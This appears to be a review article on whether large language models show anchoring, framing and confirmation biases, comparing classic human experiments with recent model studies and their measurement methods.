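# Anchoring, framing effects and confirmation bias in large language models: do they reproduce, and what causes them?

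## What do anchoring, framing and confirmation bias mean for a language model?

Psychologists documented anchoring, framing effects and confirmation bias in human judgment in the second half of the twentieth century. Researchers now test for them in large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. A framing effect occurs when answers change systematically between two logically equivalent descriptions. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or weigh evidence in ways that support a view already held.

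People now ask language models questions on which anchoring, framing and confirmation bias distort human judgment, such as how much to budget, which treatment to choose, or whether a hunch is right. The models' answers sometimes shift when they should not, but how reliably they shift, and why, is harder to establish. This section starts with the human experiments because most tests on models are adapted from them.

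### Three experiments on people

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which subjects watched the experimenters spin a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

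Tversky and Kahneman explained the gap as insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number they are given, move away from it, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably each group multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. This variant matters for language models because they also write down numbers and then continue from them.

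The spin of a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so it should not affect the estimate. Researchers can detect the error without knowing the true percentage, because two groups with the same knowledge should give about the same median whatever number the wheel shows.

Framing effects violate a similar norm. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs against it. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A, the safe option. Another group of 155 read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second had a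 one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain outcome.

Either choice is reasonable on its own, since both programs save 200 people on average and a person may like or dislike the gamble. On this account, though, a person should not like the gamble under one description and dislike it under the other. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to looking at two mountains, whose relative height should not reverse when the viewer moves. They explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Each additional life saved adds a little less to the felt gain, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each additional death also adds a little less to the felt loss, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600.

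Confirmation bias was the first of the three to be studied in the laboratory and is the least clearly defined. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and the experimenter told them whether each triple fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was just "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

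Six students gave the correct rule at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule first, most often that the numbers went up in twos, and one announced nothing. One student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, was told each time that the numbers fitted, and announced that each number was two more than the last. After that failed, she offered three wordings of roughly the same idea, that the numbers rose in equal steps, before she reached the answer. Students who were right first time wrote an average of eight triples before announcing a rule, against fewer than four for the others. They also wrote 1.79 triples that were incompatible with their stated reasons for every compatible one, compared with 0.24 for those who went wrong.

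Wason's norm, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, is to look for evidence where it could refute your guess. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this does not always mean testing cases that do not fit the guess. Suppose the guess is "increasing by two". If the true rule were "three even numbers", the triple 1, 3, 5 would fit the guess but get a "no", which would refute it. If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower than the guess, only triples that fit the guess could refute it. Wason's actual rule covers every triple that fits the guess, so all of those get a "yes", and only a triple that does not fit, such as 2, 4, 7, can expose the error. Testing cases one expects to succeed is therefore often sensible, and counting such tests does not establish a bias without also checking whether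 they could have refuted the guess.

Klayman and Ha also note that researchers have used "confirmation bias" to mean different things. Some mean a one-sided search for evidence, as in Wason's task, and others mean discounting unwelcome evidence after seeing it. In chatbots, both are easy to confuse with sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy.

### When influence is not bias

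It mattered that the subjects saw the wheel spin. Outside the laboratory, a number in a question usually does carry information. Someone who hears "does this wine cost more than 40 dollars?" may fairly suppose that 40 is in the right region, because people seldom ask such questions with absurd numbers. A model that has learned from human text has the same grounds for the same inference. So a test of anchoring needs to show more than that the number moved the answer. It needs to show that the number deserved no weight. (On what theorists call resource-rational accounts, even some anchoring on a poor hint can be a sensible economy of limited computation.)

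Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, designs the experiment around this distinction. Each question appears once with a number that the prompt attributes to an unrelated random-number generator, and once with the same number attributed to a reliable reference source. A sensible reader would ignore the random number and might give the reference some weight. Subtracting the random number's effect from the reference number's effect measures how much a model's answers depend on the number's stated source. Jhang notes that this measure is limited because the "reliable" numbers are deliberately wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that has the right answer stored may reasonably disregard the number in both cases.

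Framing calls for similar caution, because many rewordings add or drop information. "Ninety percent survive" and "ten percent die" state the same fact, but even the disease problem is slightly loose, since "200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to infer what happens to the other 400. A view that rests on good evidence should survive a weak objection, so holding on to it is confirmation bias only when the objection gets less weight than it deserves.

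### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or short strings of digits. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

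Researchers with access to these probabilities usually work with their logarithms, called log-probabilities, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn products into sums. Log-probabilities can also reveal an anchor's effect when the printed answer doesn't change. If an anchor doubles the probability of the answer "45" from 0.02 to 0.04, that answer's log-probability rises from about −3.9 to −3.2, but the most likely answer may stay the same.

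Almost all current models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to draw on other tokens when processing each token. In most language models, a rule called the causal mask limits attention to the current token and earlier ones. When an anchor comes before a question, the model therefore processes the anchor without any information from the question, but it can use the anchor when processing every token of the question.

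Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response the raters prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Many recent models also learn to write a long chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. That text joins the sequence, so an early guess in it becomes input to everything that follows, much as the students' partial product fed into their final estimate.

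"Bias" here means that a model's answers differ in a consistent direction between prompts that should get the same answer, or that its searches consistently miss the tests that could refute a guess. The term describes outputs and doesn't assume that the model believes anything or has a view to defend. Where the pattern comes from is a separate question, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes observed bias from latent bias. Observed bias appears in a model's responses and can be scored directly. Latent bias is a hypothesised tendency inside the model that can't be scored directly and that later training may bring out or cover up.

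Researchers have proposed three causes. The first is the training data. People anchor, reverse themselves and defend their opinions in writing, and a model that learns to predict this writing may learn the same patterns. The second is the causal mask, which lets earlier text influence later text but not the reverse. Some think this makes such biases inevitable. The third is RLHF, which may reward a model for biased answers if raters prefer answers that share their own biases.

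### From two prompts to a score

Early tests mostly put the classic questions to chatbots one at a time. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the disease problem to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. All three changed their preferred program with the wording on first testing, though Bard's choices were consistent on a retest in August 2023. Talboy and Fuller also posed the United Nations question with the number 95. Bard answered 54 percent at first and 28 percent on the retest, and they concluded that all three models had arguably ignored the anchor. The design cannot show whether the anchor affected the answers, because it used only one anchor and had no version of the question without it.

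Later work compares treatment and control prompts, two prompts that are identical except that one contains the bias-inducing element. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote such pairs for 30 biases. In one anchoring pair, the control prompt casts the model as a marketing manager with a budget to allocate and asks "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?", with eleven options from 0 to 100 percent. The treatment prompt first adds the question whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent. The two prompts go to the model in separate calls, so the control answer cannot leak into the treatment. (The 87 comes with no stated origin, so a reader could take it for a hint, and a shift on this item is weaker evidence of bias than a shift after a spin of the wheel.)

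Malberg and colleagues turn each pair of answers into a score between −1 and 1:

m = k · (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the control and treatment answers, the y's are reference values, and k is a constant. Suppose the anchor, 87, serves as both reference values and k is 1. If the control answer is 50 percent and the treatment answer is 70, their distances from the anchor are 37 and 17, and the score is 20/37, or 0.54. If the treatment answer were 30 instead, the score would be (37 − 57)/57, or −0.35. Itzhak and colleagues interpret a positive score as a shift in the direction the human bias predicts, a negative score as a shift in the opposite direction, and a score near zero as no systematic shift.

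An average score near zero can hide large shifts that cancel out. When the anchor is the reference, the score is the fraction of the distance to the anchor that the answer moved, not the size of the move. Going from 80 to 90 percent therefore scores 0.57, more than going from 50 to 70. The choice of model, the exact prompt and chance variation between runs are further confounds.

The anchoring index measures anchoring more directly for numerical estimates. It is the difference between the estimates under a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates copy the anchors. The median estimates from the wheel of fortune experiment give an index of (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36.

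Many quantities are better compared by ratio, and for these Jhang computes the index on natural logarithms, with anchors at the true value times 1.5 and divided by 1.5. Say the truth is 100. The anchors are then 150 and 66.7, which lie at unequal distances from 100 in plain numbers but at equal distances on a log scale. If a model's estimate is 110 after the high anchor and 90 after the low one, the index is

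ln(110/90) / ln(150/66.7) = 0.20 / 0.81 ≈ 0.25

so the estimates moved about a quarter of the way that the anchors did. The choice of scale affects the result. The wheel-of-fortune medians, worth 0.36 in plain numbers, come to 0.31 on logarithms, and an index from one study is comparable with an index from another only if both used the same scale.

The index also doesn't show which anchor changed the estimates. Estimates of 100 and 122 would give the same 0.25 as 90 and 110, but if the model answers 100 without an anchor, only the high anchor had an effect in the first pair. Jhang therefore also asks each question once with no anchor.

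## How far does an irrelevant number move a model's answer?

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, replaced the wheel of fortune with a slot machine. They took 50 factual questions, such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, from a database of anchoring studies on people. They asked the models each question on its own, after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64", and after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 79". The wording comes from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which separates tasks that only mention an irrelevant number from tasks that build the anchor into a two-step conversation.

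The six models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Owusu and Feldman tested a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model from each of two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A distilled model is trained further on text from a larger model, in this case the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Owusu and Feldman computed the log-probability of nine fixed candidate answers per question instead of collecting written answers, so their method can't measure answers outside that list. For Gandhi, the candidates were ages between 64 and 79. The researchers averaged each log-probability over the answer's tokens to avoid penalising longer answers, then rescaled the nine results into probabilities that sum to 1.

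A model's certainty on a question is the highest probability that any candidate gets without an anchor. Its error is the distance between the true value and the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, again without an anchor. The anchor's effect is the total variation distance between the probabilities with and without it:

TVD = ½ · Σ |P(y | no anchor) − P(y | anchor)|

The distance runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that moved between answers. If an anchor moves 0.1 of the probability from the answer 78 to 64, the distance is 0.1.

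Across 600 comparisons, the anchors moved the models' answers less when certainty was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a distance about 0.04 smaller. Error had no detectable effect after controlling for certainty (p = 0.48). So the slot machine's number moves a model that is confidently wrong about Gandhi's age about as little as one that is confidently right, and it moves an uncertain model more, even if that model's average guess is close. The main findings held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

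### Weak priors and missing knowledge

A model's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible answers before it sees an anchor. Simple arithmetic suggests why the shape of the prior matters more than its accuracy. Suppose an anchor doubles the odds of the answer 64 against the answer 70. If the model had split its probability 40 to 60 between them, 64 rises to 57 percent. If the split was 5 to 95, 64 rises to between 9 and 10 percent. The same doubling adds 17 percentage points in the first case and fewer than 5 in the second, whether or not 70 is correct. This arithmetic may explain some of the link between a model's certainty and its resistance to anchors.

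Anchors still move a model less on facts it has learned, because it usually puts most of its probability on one answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on both general-knowledge quantities and invented ones. On general-knowledge quantities, the median anchoring index was exactly 0, whatever personality the prompt assigned and whether or not it named the experiment. On invented quantities, such as facts about commodities that do not exist, the median index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose's benchmark for people is about 0.49.

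People often have partial knowledge of a quantity and rely on the anchor for the rest. Bose points out that this pattern is missing from the gpt-oss results. The test items also leave out partial knowledge, because the model either knew the answer or could not have known it. Confidence and knowledge go together in both cases, so the results can't show which of them protects a model. Owusu and Feldman's questions fall in between, and on those, confidence predicted resistance to the anchor.

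The base models also tended to be less affected by the anchor when their certainty was higher, but this showed only when each model was analysed separately. Llama's base model had a clear slope of −0.055, and Qwen's had a weaker one of −0.023, which fell just short of significance. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the two, the slope almost disappeared (−0.012, p = 0.54). It was significantly steeper for the instruction-tuned and distilled models, which could suggest that later training makes confidence a better guide to the anchor's effect. But Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models' certainty scores are on different scales, so a score that is confident for one is ordinary for the other.

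High anchors moved the probabilities more than low ones, and the difference was significant in four of the six models taken separately. The total variation distance counts any movement, including movement away from the anchor, so the direction of the shifts has to be checked separately. Over all six models, 82.5 percent of shifts went toward the anchor, and in the base models at least 92 percent did, for both high and low anchors. In the instruction-tuned models, 78 to 86 percent of shifts went toward the anchor when it was high, but only 50 to 64 percent when it was low. The 50 percent figure, from Qwen's instruction-tuned model, is what chance would produce. Owusu and Feldman say that in such cases the distance may be measuring general instability. Their control prompt has no extra sentence, so part of the movement could come from adding any sentence, even one without a number.

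Other studies also find large differences between models. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured log-probabilities in six older open models and found that most shifts went toward the anchor but varied substantially in size. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13 percent for GPT-4o and just under 6 percent for GPT-4.5 in a pricing task with 20 runs per condition. The remaining models gave the same price in every run, whatever the anchor.

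### Judges that see an earlier score

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models. A text that scores below a threshold goes back for revision, and the judge model then grades the revised version, often with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score changes the new one.

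Kapetanovic and colleagues used 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judge models scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the three conditions, the judge saw the text with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was drawn at random from 0 to 3.99, so it had no connection with the text. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting. Of the 192,000 evaluations attempted, 185,271 returned a usable score.

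The table compares the condition with the prior score to the condition with no history. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
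| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. The two rises in pass rate at the bottom are within the margin of error. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since the smallest Llama model moved most and the middle one least. The intervals reflect variation between texts, because thousands of repeated calls on the same 20 texts reveal little about other texts. Code review dropped by an average of only 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for each of the other kinds of text.

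It is less clear whether the number itself lowered the scores. For one piece of creative writing, Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The mean score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note alone and 4.36 with a prior score, and practically the same for all four prior scores. An anchor in Tversky and Kahneman's sense should lower the score more at 1.0 than at 3.9. This looks more like stricter grading whenever the prompt shows that an earlier attempt failed. On a summarization task, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score, which amounts to an anchoring index of 0.27 over that range. No prior score was above the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a prior score above it would raise the new score. The prompts with a prior score also added an attempt number, whose effect is unknown.

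Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested 441 real marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors when it saw only the message, and 11.3 percent when the prompt also contained the classifier's wrong label. For the 219 messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers added a wrong label to the prompt, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. It switched to the added label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without it.

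### Error counts, pictures and prices

A stated number can have a much stronger effect when it answers the question the model has to work out. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English and asked them to list and count the grammatical errors in each. Some prompts stated an error count. In one version this count was two too high and in another it was two too low, so the anchors were four errors apart.

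GPT-4o's total rose by 3.74 errors between the low and the high count, Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3.61, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.54 and GPT-5.4's by 3.29. Dividing by four gives anchoring indices between 0.82 and 0.94. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved by only 0.21 and 0.14 errors, for indices of about 0.05 and 0.04. The Gemini models also reported two to three fewer errors than the human annotator under every prompt, so a general tendency to under-report errors may explain their small shifts. Yang does not treat these shifts as evidence of general robustness.

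The models' lists of errors changed along with their totals. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one ("theirselves") when the prompt gave no count. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five false ones, including four about spaces that weren't in the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in another passage without a count, but two when the stated count was two. Even an inflated count reduced GPT-5.4's overcounting. Without a count, it reported about seven more errors per passage than the annotator did. When the stated count was two too high, it reported exactly that count every time.

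On 83 of the passages, Yang compared a score based on the total number of errors reported with a score based on the corrections themselves, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating the true count in the prompt raised the count score by 0.22 on average and the correction score by 0.04. Most of the gain in the count score came from the model repeating the number it was given, so grading proofreading by the number of errors found can overstate how much the model has improved.

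Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also respond to numbers in the picture. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, collected 700 street scenes from 14 cities and printed "Rate this image as X/10" on each, with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Six models then scored the visual appeal of every version from 0 to 10. The printed number accounted for between 18 and 77 percent of the variance in the scores, depending on the model (η² of 0.18 to 0.77). The effect was largest in Qwen3-VL-8B. When asked for a score without written reasoning, it returned exactly the printed number for 2, 4, 6 and 8 on all 700 images. The effect was smallest in Gemma-4-E4B, whose scores moved by 0.63 points on average.

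Shalankin describes the effect as 2.5 times larger than that of severe image degradation. This is generous, because it compares an average shift of 2.09 points from the numbers with an average of 0.85 from several grades of blur and compression, and moderate compression raised the scores. The heaviest blur, which left the scenes almost unrecognisable, lowered scores by 2.15 points, about as much as the printed numbers shifted them in the one model tested.

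In a negotiation, the anchor is the opening offer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model sell a product to another. The buyer's prompt gave it a target price and permission to pay more for a really good item. The seller's prompt explained the anchoring effect and how to use it: "make an initial offer higher than the target price". Takenami and colleagues conclude that anchoring influenced the models as it does people. Jhang cites their study as evidence that reasoning models anchor less.

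### When following the number would be sensible

Arguably, these models were often responding reasonably. A high opening offer is some evidence of what the seller will accept. The text on Shalankin's images is worded as an instruction, and a model that writes "8" after reading "Rate this image as 8/10" has arguably done what it was asked. Yang presents the count as a fact and asks for all the errors, and accepts that this design can't separate anchoring from following instructions or copying. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their scores at random, but the judges had no access to that information, and a low score on an earlier attempt would normally be a reason to look more closely.

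In the marketing-message experiment, the old labels deserved some weight because the classifier that produced them was about as accurate as GPT-4.1. The classifier was right on 219 of the 441 messages. GPT-4.1, seeing only the message, was right on 215, made up of 167 that the classifier got right and 48 that it got wrong. GPT-4.1 did worse with the labels because the experiment showed it only wrong ones. The result still matters to an engineer who wants an independent second opinion, but by itself it doesn't show that the model weighed the evidence badly.

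Changing the wording but keeping the number gives some idea of how much the stated source matters. On three of the vision-language models, Shalankin also tried "Score: X/10", "Another person rated this X/10" and a bare "X/10". All the wordings had an effect overall, though the bare number had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. "Score" had the largest effect, and another person's rating generally had the smallest. This ranking fits copying better than sensible inference, because a model that treated the number as evidence about the picture should give more weight to another viewer's rating than to an unexplained label.

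A stricter test uses a number that the prompt identifies as irrelevant. AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues released in 2026, treats plausible and irrelevant anchors as separate cases. With Jhang's random-number prompts, Qwen3-8B, a small model running without a chain of thought, had an average anchoring index of about 0.95 on the logarithmic scale. The high anchors were 2.25 times the low ones, so this index means that the model's estimates after a high anchor were typically about 2.15 times its estimates after a low one. Sensible use of the number can't explain this difference, because the prompts had already identified the number as random.

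The same random numbers had little effect on gpt-oss-120b. Its index was 0.04, which corresponds to a difference of about 3 percent between its high and low estimates. The late-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic models in that experiment also had small indices. A low index can mean that the model identified the number as irrelevant, or that it had the answer stored and could respond without using the number.

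Bose found indices near 1 for gpt-oss-120B on invented quantities, so the same model behaves very differently when it has no stored knowledge to use. But Bose concedes that returning the anchor may be the most reasonable answer when the prompt contains no other information. To tell bias from reasonable use of the anchor in a large model, Bose proposes questions on which the model has partial knowledge that the anchor could override. The slot-machine questions meet this condition for models of seven or eight billion parameters, and most of the shifts in their answers were toward a number that could not have helped.

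## Do models answer differently when only the wording changes?

Rewording a question without changing its meaning adds no information that could justify a different answer. This differs from anchoring, which adds a number to the prompt, even if it's a useless one from a slot machine.

A framing effect shifts a model's answers in a direction that the wording predicts. Small changes in phrasing or formatting can also change the answers, but in no particular direction. To separate the two, researchers can run each prompt several times to measure chance variation, and paraphrase it within the same frame to measure variation due to word choice. A framing effect should produce a difference between frames that is larger than this variation and in the same direction in most scenarios.

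### A sure thing or a gamble

The disease problem initially reversed the choices of all three chatbots that Talboy and Fuller tested in 2023, but it is so famous that it may have been in the models' training data. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four scenarios with the same structure. The scenarios put 600 people at risk in an outbreak, $600,000 in a fund, 600 pieces of equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves everything or nothing. Each scenario has a gain version and a loss version, so a difference between topics can't be mistaken for an effect of wording. Six models answered every version 30 times, with a single letter and no chain of thought.

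All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording. The gap was smallest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose it 97 percent of the time under the gain wording and 70 percent under the loss wording. GPT-4.1 fell from 100 to 38 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick from 84 to 5 percent. Among Tversky and Kahneman's students, the share fell from 72 to 22 percent. So the models shifted in the same direction as people, and some shifted more. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the runs were repeated, but four scenarios are a small sample of the decisions people face.

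Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four of seven short cards about the options before choosing. With two cards, the gap shrank in every model, to 2 points in Qwen3 235B but only to 44 in Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points without cards to 36 with two, but rose to 66 with four. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so a smaller gap may mean that the gamble looked worse under either wording. The prompt's format also changed when cards became available.

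The same study included 198 students. When they decided after opening at most one card, their share of safe choices differed by 19 points between gain and loss scenarios. But the students saw each topic in only one frame and saw the gain scenarios first, so this gap can't be compared directly with the models' gaps.

Chain of thought may affect how sensitive a model is to framing. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that framing changed the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. However, reasoning models do change their answers with the framing when a user asks for advice.

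### Advice on the same odds

Suppose someone is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. They tell a model either that the investment has a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome or that it has a 40 percent chance of not leading to one. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 240 scenarios like this in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law. They set the chance of success at 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent and asked seven models for a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) and a rating of the action's risk from 1 to 5.

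The recommendation changed with the wording in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4 percent. Only 42 of these changes were between yes and no. In 1,301 cases the recommendation went from uncertain under the gain wording to no under the loss wording, and in another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. These two shifts toward caution under the loss wording make up 92 percent of all the changes, a lopsided pattern that general sensitivity to phrasing would not produce.

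| Model | Recommendations that changed (%) | Mean rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2 | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4 | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6 | 0.115 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before they answer, yet they changed about a third of their recommendations. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' findings because the tasks differ. In a choice between two gambles, a model can calculate that the options are worth the same under either wording. Whether to invest in a friend's startup depends on preferences that the prompt leaves out, so a model can work out less of the answer by calculation.

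The direction of the effect also differs from the disease problem, where loss wording makes people and models more willing to gamble. In that problem, the loss wording also describes the safe option, in which 400 people die for certain. In Zhang and colleagues' prompts, it describes only the action being considered, which makes that action look worse. Psychologists call this second kind of framing attribute framing, and Jhang also tests it with matched pairs of prompts.

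The loss wording raised the seven models' risk scores by an average of 0.285 points. The rise was 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20 percent and fell steadily to 0.109 at 80 percent. The loss wording also made the written answers sound riskier. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced which, and they scored the descriptions from the loss wording as riskier by 0.27 points on their own five-point scale.

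Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the effect depended on their templates. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran three of the models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) three times on each prompt. The mean rise in the risk score was 0.363 for both the templates and the conversational versions. This is the model's risk score under the loss wording minus its score under the gain wording, averaged over all pairs, and not a measure of risk-taking itself. For example, the average would be 0.36 if the loss wording raised the score by one point in 36 of every 100 pairs and didn't change it in the rest. The prompt never defined what a 2 or a 4 meant, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

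Recommendations changed about as often in the conversational versions (34.2 percent) as in the templates (36.8 percent). When Zhang and colleagues repeated a conversational prompt in the same frame, the answers disagreed in 7.1 percent of comparisons. Between frames they disagreed in 34.3 percent, so chance variation explains only a small part of the effect. That baseline is low because the researchers used the least random setting, and repeated answers would presumably disagree more often at the settings chatbots normally use.

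Some individual models' rates differed between the two tests, even though the average was stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 32.6 percent of its recommendations in the full benchmark and 14.1 percent in the conversational test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 22.8 to 32.0 percent. The conversational test used far fewer scenarios, which may account for some of these differences.

### Are the two wordings equivalent?

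A 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of failure describe the same odds, so debiasing methods such as DeFrame (2026) aim to make a model give the same answer to both. But someone who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, and an adviser could reasonably respond to that worry. A stricter test would tell the model that a coin toss had picked the wording, so the wording would reveal nothing about the speaker's concerns. Jhang similarly attributed anchors to a random-number generator.

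This problem is larger in the study with the most dramatic result, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). The study gave 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of a vote. In Scenario A, every living human must choose option A or option B. Anyone who chooses A survives, but anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of people choose B. In Scenario B, those who choose B die if more than half of people choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Both prompts ask which option the model would choose if it were a living person.

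Each model answered each prompt 20 times, for 3,280 responses in all. Models chose option B 4.3 percent of the time in Scenario A and 68.8 percent in Scenario B. Excluding refusals and responses with no clear choice widens the gap slightly, to 4.5 against 76.5 percent.

Wang and Zhang present a table in which the two scenarios have identical outcomes. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B survive if at least half of people do the same. To get there, a reader has to fill in several things:

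- Scenario A never states that people who choose B survive if B gets at least half the votes.
- Scenario B never states that option A is safe when A wins, and it has no rule for an exact tie.
- Only Scenario A specifies that every living human is voting.

Taken literally, the two texts are not equivalent. In one, anyone who picks A is guaranteed to survive, and in the other, a majority for B is guaranteed to save everyone. Still, most readers would fill these gaps in the same way, and an exact tie among billions of voters hardly matters.

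A reader who saw that the rules were the same in both scenarios could still have a reason to answer differently. Option A protects the voter in both, so the reason to choose B is to help save the other people who choose it. The strength of that reason depends on how many people will choose B. If everyone reads the same text, presenting B as the way for everyone to survive will probably attract more votes for B, which makes each further vote for B more useful. This doesn't happen in the disease problem, because nobody else is choosing.

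Wang and Zhang used only one pair of prompts, without paraphrases. Their 20 trials per prompt, at a setting with little randomness, show that the contrast is repeatable for those two texts, but not whether the cooperative emphasis or some other difference between the texts caused it. The effect also varied widely between model families. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25 to 35 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

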